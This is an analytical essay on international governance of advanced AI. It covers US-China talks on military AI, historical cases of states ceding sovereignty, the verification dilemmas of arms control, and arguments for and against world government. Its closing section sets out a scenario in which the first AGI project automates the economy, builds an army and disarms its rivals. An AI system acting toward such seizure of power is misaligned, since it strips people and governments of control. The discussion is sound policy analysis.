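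The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as a future meeting. There is no public confirmation that it took place on the planned date or produced any result. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such requirements would be a larger step than the channel, because each government would then have to control its own companies.

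The dialogue also belongs to the same set of talks as tariffs and coal exports, and economic officials lead it. This gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. The two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes. He added that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

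The evidence for this agreement comes mainly from the American side. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

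The wording could allow a commander to approve a whole operation once and let AI choose every target, or it could require a commander to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider watching a drone attack could not tell whether a person had approved it.

Formal approval might also be a weak safeguard in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects repeated fatal mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or widen a war.

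Rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected. Bessent described Chinese models as dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This rivalry makes an agreement on AI development harder to reach than one on military decisions. Both armies can keep a person in charge of those decisions without either country falling behind in AI, but a limit on development would affect which country leads.

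In November Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). But he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He appears willing to discuss rules with China that he can accept or refuse himself, but not to give an international body authority over American companies. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

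Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met in Shenzhen. Their governments, three of the five that can block a change to the UN Charter, announced understandings on UN reform and on a dialogue to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), but the United States had not published the document. Their joint statement also criticised the International Criminal Court and insisted that state officials should be immune from its prosecutions.

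Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By late November they had not publicly committed even to the measures in the first stage of MIRI's plan, which include a promise not to be first to use AI against power grids and hospitals. They could make such a promise without a new institution, though checking that they kept it would be difficult.

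## Is sovereignty the main obstacle? The cases compared

Governments have given up some control over coal, satellites, ozone-depleting chemicals and even questions of war and peace. But no great power in these cases let an outside body that it could not block decide which weapons it may have.

| Case | Trigger | Phase reached | Strongest binding power accepted | Where progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
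| United Nations, 1945 | Second World War | Institutional redesign | Security Council orders on peace and security | Orders against a permanent member; a standing force |
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Hiroshima | Proposals only | None | The order of control and disarmament; penalties without a veto |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Fear that more states would get the bomb | Treaty | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Disarmament by the nuclear powers; states that leave |
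| European coal and steel, 1951 | Recovery of German industry | Institutional redesign | Majority decisions of the High Authority | A common army, in 1954 |
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | The American lead in satellites | Treaty and joint organisation | Weighted votes on a commercial system | Control over regional systems |
| Ozone, 1985 onwards | Scientific warnings, then the ozone hole | Treaty, partly supranational | Two-thirds votes to tighten existing limits | New chemicals, which still need ratification |
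| Biological weapons, 1972 onwards | No single crisis | Treaty | A ban, with complaints to the Security Council | Inspections, in 2001 |
| International Criminal Court, 1998 | A campaign by willing governments | Treaty and new court | Trials for crimes on members' territory | Arrests of people whom powerful states protect |
| Pandemics, 2005 onwards | SARS, then COVID-19 | Treaty | Duties to report outbreaks | Visits without permission; vaccines in return for samples |
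| UN Emergency Platform, 2021 to 2024 | COVID-19 | Informal initiative | None | Standing authority to call a meeting |
| Advanced AI, 2023 to 2026 | Rapid progress, then the July 2026 break-ins | Mostly informal initiative | None on dangerous development | Limits on what companies build |

These cases are not a fair sample, because all are well known and nearly all involved the United States. Counting successes and failures would therefore prove little, but a single case can still disprove a general claim.

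### The argument from sovereignty

The argument that sovereignty is the main obstacle runs as follows:

1. One state can impose a catastrophic risk on all the others.
2. Controlling that risk therefore takes rules that bind unwilling states.
3. A rule binds a state only if the state consents to it.
4. The states whose consent matters most would also give up the most.
5. Reform therefore stalls when it reaches binding power over security.

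*What if states don't listen?*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, defends a similar view. It sorts the reasons states fail to act into ignorance, lack of means, weak incentives and outright refusal. It argues that people working on catastrophic risks have neglected refusal, and that many of their plans cannot work without restrictions on sovereignty.

Any country with suitable laboratories could expose the rest of the world to an engineered pathogen. But only nine states could start a nuclear war, and perhaps only two have leading AI developers. When so few states create a danger, an agreement among them could remove most of it without a body that governs everyone.

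Unwilling states can also become willing. China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until richer countries offered to pay for substitutes. One of the essay's examples is Indonesia, which withheld bird flu samples from foreign laboratories. But Indonesia was asking for affordable vaccines, so this was closer to a weak incentive than to outright refusal. In other cases a binding rule was not enough. The Soviet Union accepted the ban on biological weapons but broke it for almost two decades, because nobody could check whether it was complying.

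The claim about consent is too strong, because consent is a firm requirement mainly for states that are too powerful to coerce. A state can consent once to a procedure and later lose a vote, as members of the European Coal and Steel Community could. Some states have had little choice. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors, although Iraqi officials obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of states that never joined.

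Powerful states have often given up less than others. Nobody could found the UN or stop the spread of nuclear weapons without them, so they could demand exemptions. They accepted real limits when they expected to gain, as the United States did with CFCs, or when their influence was already shrinking, as American influence was in Intelsat.

France's rejection of a European army and the lack of limits on AI development both fit the conclusion that reform stalls at binding power over security. But inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention enter American military sites, and 188 states must obey Security Council orders that they cannot veto. Other reforms stalled well before they reached security. Governments are still arguing about vaccines in the pandemic talks, and they rejected an Emergency Platform that could only have called meetings. The argument holds for great powers and their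 own weapons, but it is a much weaker explanation of why reform fails in general.

### Why inspections can frighten an honest state

Distrust is the strongest alternative explanation. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rival states could all save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

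As in the atomic talks of 1946, the difficulty is that inspectors looking for cheating also see things an enemy could use. An agreement therefore has to require enough openness to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that avoiding an arms race is worth 10 in total to two states, which can divide the benefit as they like. One of them could gain 4 by secretly arming, but would lose its share if caught. It will comply only if its share multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least 4.

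| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Share the inspected state needs | Left for the inspecting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 30% | 13.3 | Nothing, so there is no deal |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 8 | 2 |
| Intrusive inspections | 80% | 5 | 5 |

Before counting what inspectors learn, an agreement with intrusive inspections is worth 5 to a state, and one with limited inspections is worth 2. Suppose intrusive inspections reveal information that would improve the inspecting state's position in a war by 7. That state would do better to take the information and break the agreement than to keep it. If limited inspections reveal secrets worth 3, they fail for the same reason. No deal then works, although both states would be better off without an arms race.

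Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow it, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Limits on large warships worked better because spies could count ships without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could observe for itself.

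The test-ban talks of 1963 show how narrow the gap over inspections can be. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors.

Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help a state both check an agreement and plan an attack. Technology with both civilian and military uses, the subject of Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is especially hard to check. In Daley's summary of their work, a missile silo is easy to recognise from a distance, but a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

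Daley expects similar trouble with AI. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can expand its computing power and which sites work for its armed forces. He wants systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and that let the country confirm they collected nothing more. He says it is still conjecture whether such systems would hold up against a determined government.

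Much of this distrust would remain even if governments stopped caring about their legal independence, because they would still fear attack. But in a deeper sense, the distrust does come from sovereignty. Many theorists of international relations hold that states fear one another because no higher authority can protect them. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) draw on these theories to argue that some form of world governance will probably emerge. Even if they are right, the trade-off would be most severe during the transition, because states would have to accept inspectors and reduce their armies while they could still attack one another.

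Hostile states sometimes reach agreements. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Distrust makes agreements harder to reach, but it also gives rivals more to gain from them.

### Money, beliefs and parliaments

Disputes over costs and benefits would continue without sovereignty, since regions of a single country also argue about who pays. Sovereignty makes these disputes harder to settle because any state can hold out for better terms. Money often helps settle them, as it did in the ozone talks. The pandemic talks are harder because the benefit on offer is vaccines, which private companies would have to supply during an emergency, when every government wants them.

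Disagreement about the risk is also largely separate from sovereignty. A world parliament could be as divided over AI as governments are now. Agreement about the danger would help but might not be enough. In 1946 governments knew what an atomic bomb could do, and the talks still failed. Governments that agreed AI was dangerous might still disagree about how much a lead was worth. Daley notes that if a large lead would give a lasting advantage, the leading state would have little reason even to warn its rival about large training runs.

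Opposition in national parliaments is closer to a sovereignty problem. The US Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations, and French deputies blocked the European army after four other parliaments had approved it. Opponents can also resist a treaty without openly objecting to it, by repeatedly raising the standard of proof. In the test-ban debate, some warned that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The method was real, but Daley says opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

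Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is a separate cause. They argue that hawks can block agreements because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy them would be too intrusive for the other side. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics can also encourage states to limit their weapons, because a change of leader or a period of unrest makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain.

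Governments also hold back from weapons agreements to gain something in other disputes. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that seeming too eager for a deal may invite a rival to demand concessions elsewhere. Russian officials, for example, might want to save nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Sovereignty makes this ordinary bargaining possible because each government can withhold its consent.

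The exemptions that great powers claim for themselves are the clearest form of the sovereignty problem. One World Trust's *Fixing Things Faster*, an undated post by a British group that studies global governance, observes that powerful countries want to keep their privileges and that the countries harmed by them lack the power to act. *What if states don't listen?* argues that great powers do sometimes obey outside rulings, citing the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States has lost nearly half of its cases and China a third. But after years of accepting adverse rulings, the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

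Sovereignty is therefore the main obstacle to a world body with authority over the great powers' own forces. It is a weaker explanation for the deadlock over vaccines and for the lack of biological inspectors, which had more to do with secrecy and doubts about detection. On AI, the obstacles are hard to separate. The American government rejects global rules in the name of sovereignty, but it also doubts that the danger justifies slowing down and fears losing its lead to China.

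### Do crises help?

If sovereignty were the only obstacle, a frightening enough crisis might persuade governments to give some of it up. The governments that responded to the crises below all survived, but the crises had very different results.

| Crisis | Did it affect the states that had to agree in similar ways? | Was the cause clear? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Yes, among the main Allies | Yes | The UN Charter |
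| Hiroshima, 1945 | No; one state had the bomb | Yes | No treaty on atomic energy |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Binding limits agreed in about two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, across much of Europe | Yes, after a delay | A duty to report accidents, agreed in five months |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | Mostly | Yes | Wider inspections for states that accept them |
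| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No; the victims were in the United States | Not for years | More secret biodefence and no inspectors |
| COVID-19 | Partly; richer countries got vaccines first | Disputed | Modest new health rules and an unfinished treaty |
| AI break-ins, July 2026 | No; most of the response was American | Yes | Voluntary promises and an incident channel |

Governments agreed most quickly when a crisis threatened them in similar ways and the new rule required little of them. After Chernobyl, they only had to promise to report nuclear accidents. A clear cause seems to have mattered less, since governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had proved what was destroying the ozone layer. The cause of the destruction at Hiroshima was obvious, but afterward one government had a weapon that the others lacked. COVID-19 harmed every country, but quarrels over vaccines and the virus's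 origin gave governments new reasons to distrust one another.

Governments agreed on Intelsat, the ban on biological weapons and the mine ban without a disaster to prompt them. The table leaves out crises that led to no reform, because people seldom remember them as missed opportunities, so it probably makes crises look more useful for reform than they are.

Only the Second World War led to a body that could give states binding orders. The war killed tens of millions of people, and the main founders of the UN were already allies.

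One World Trust says governments reform global institutions in three circumstances: after a major crisis, when powerful countries see a threat to their interests, or when leaders become convinced that a particular problem needs joint action. It rules out waiting for a crisis when the threat is to human survival, because a nuclear war, for example, could spread too fast for anyone to contain and might leave no governments to draw the lessons. One World Trust prefers to start with willing states, and points out that only 26 signed the wartime declaration from which the UN grew. But those 26 included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, so the example shows that a small group can found a strong institution if it has the right members.

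A smaller warning would be more useful, but reformers cannot count on getting one. Laboratory accidents can reveal poor safety before a leak starts a pandemic, but a limited nuclear exchange might escalate. The AI break-ins of 2026 led to little more than promises.

### What sovereignty protects

Sovereignty can be an obstacle, but the need for consent also protects states that could not defend themselves by force. A world body might inspect and punish weak states while leaving strong ones alone. *What if states don't listen?* accepts this possibility and replies that selective justice may be better than none when human survival is at stake. That could be true if weak states were the main danger, but most of the danger from nuclear weapons and advanced AI comes from the strong states that such a system would probably spare. States that expected unfair treatment would also have more reason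 to hide what they were doing.

Separate governments can also try different policies and learn from the results. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin, who favours open borders and dislikes nationalism, adds that people can leave a badly governed country, which would be impossible under a world government. He doubts that a federal constitution would keep such a government small, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

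In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that each country has the right to decide how to use AI, except where it could cause truly catastrophic harm. He doubts that anyone could enforce even that exception without watching every use of AI in the world. This objection is strongest against rules on how people use AI, because rules on the largest training runs would require inspectors to watch far fewer places.

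The gravest objection is that a world government could become a tyranny with no rival left to overthrow it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that totalitarian regimes have ended through defeat by outside enemies or trouble over succession. A world government would have no outside enemies, and new technology might help its rulers live longer or choose loyal successors. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for creating a world government.

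Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37%, but 37% is the chance that it stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is about 63%, which strengthens his case. The 1% figure is only an illustration, though, and there has never been a world government from which to estimate the true rate.

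Somin thinks a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement. This is plausible for greenhouse gases, because a handful of economies produce most of them. It is less plausible for engineered pathogens, because one careless laboratory outside the agreement could start a pandemic.

### Bostrom's argument for global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for accepting some of these dangers. His 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been helpful or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The reply *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his definition of devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of global output for more than a decade.

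Bostrom thinks the present world order has two weaknesses: governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when each has a strong reason not to. If a technology let one person kill millions, governments would need extremely effective policing. If a technology instead rewarded whichever state attacked first, policing would not help, and the world would need an authority that could stop states from using it.

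Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that failed to monitor its own people would endanger all the others. An outside authority would have to make that country act, even if its constitution protected privacy. This is the strongest argument against sovereignty, because paying most states to cooperate or forming a coalition of the willing would not be enough.

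Bostrom also argues that governments cannot safely wait until the danger is obvious, because international agreements can take decades and a discovery might leave only days to respond. The cases support his claim that agreements are slow. States took six years to widen nuclear inspections after the discovery in Iraq, and the pandemic treaty is still unfinished almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared.

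He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen global governance and policing, but he does not claim that it outweighs every reason against doing so. He acknowledges that a harmful ideology could capture a world government and prevent anyone from trying an alternative. He suggests reformers might begin with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials. These would fit within the treaty phase.

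Jebari and Adler go further and think a world system of governance would make war between great powers less likely, slow arms races and help states deal with shared problems. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes an older debate between supporters of a full world state and supporters of looser forms of governance, and Jebari and Adler count both as possible routes. They cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who expects a world state within about 200 years because people and nations want a secure right to equal recognition. They also discuss John Mearsheimer, who thinks that institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot overcome their rivalry. The failures over nuclear disarmament and AI fit Mearsheimer's view better. The High Authority is harder for him to explain, although the United States was then protecting western Europe.

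*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global government would probably increase the total risk to humanity. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how often a dictatorship under a world government would be as bad as extinction, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, which is about 0.18% a year. If we accept Somin's 1% yearly chance of dictatorship and suppose that one such dictatorship in ten would be permanent and as bad as extinction, a world government would add a risk of 0.1% a year, so it would have to remove more than half of the existing risk to be worthwhile. If only one dictatorship in a hundred were that bad, removing about a twentieth would be enough.

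Limiting an authority's scope might reduce the danger of tyranny. Bostrom's argument requires only the power to prevent the worst disasters, and the ozone treaty shows that states can confine majority voting to one subject. But an authority able to stop a nuclear power from arming would need overwhelming force of its own or the reliable support of states that had it, so it would be powerful even if its legal mandate were narrow.

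### An AI project that becomes a world government

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a world authority might arise without governments choosing to create one, contrary to what most of the debate assumes. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions its systems follow, and by default the project's board would have the final say. If those systems quickly developed much more capable ones, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals. Its board would then decide what happened to everyone else, including whether to give power back.

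This outcome depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and staying within one project. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take control of it. A project run by one government might have to share its models if other countries threatened war or cut off equipment for making chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, because its members could resist any member that became authoritarian.

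They offer several tentative recommendations. A group of democratic governments should run the project under temporary rules and renegotiate them after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's members did. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. They acknowledge that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

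MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons for leaving most countries out. One is that the United States would probably refuse to share power with the whole world. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

They also argue that most of the gain in representation comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person to a hundred million is a hundred-million-fold increase in the number of people represented, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase. By this measure, replacing one ruler with ten is as great an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to everyone alive. The billions left out would have good reason to reject that measure.

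MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that excluded countries might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. They want the project to offer those countries large benefits and credible reassurances that it will respect their sovereignty. But a promise from a project that could disarm every other state would be worth little if only the project could enforce it. Excluded countries would need some way to enforce the promise before the project became that powerful, such as control over chips or equipment the project still needed.
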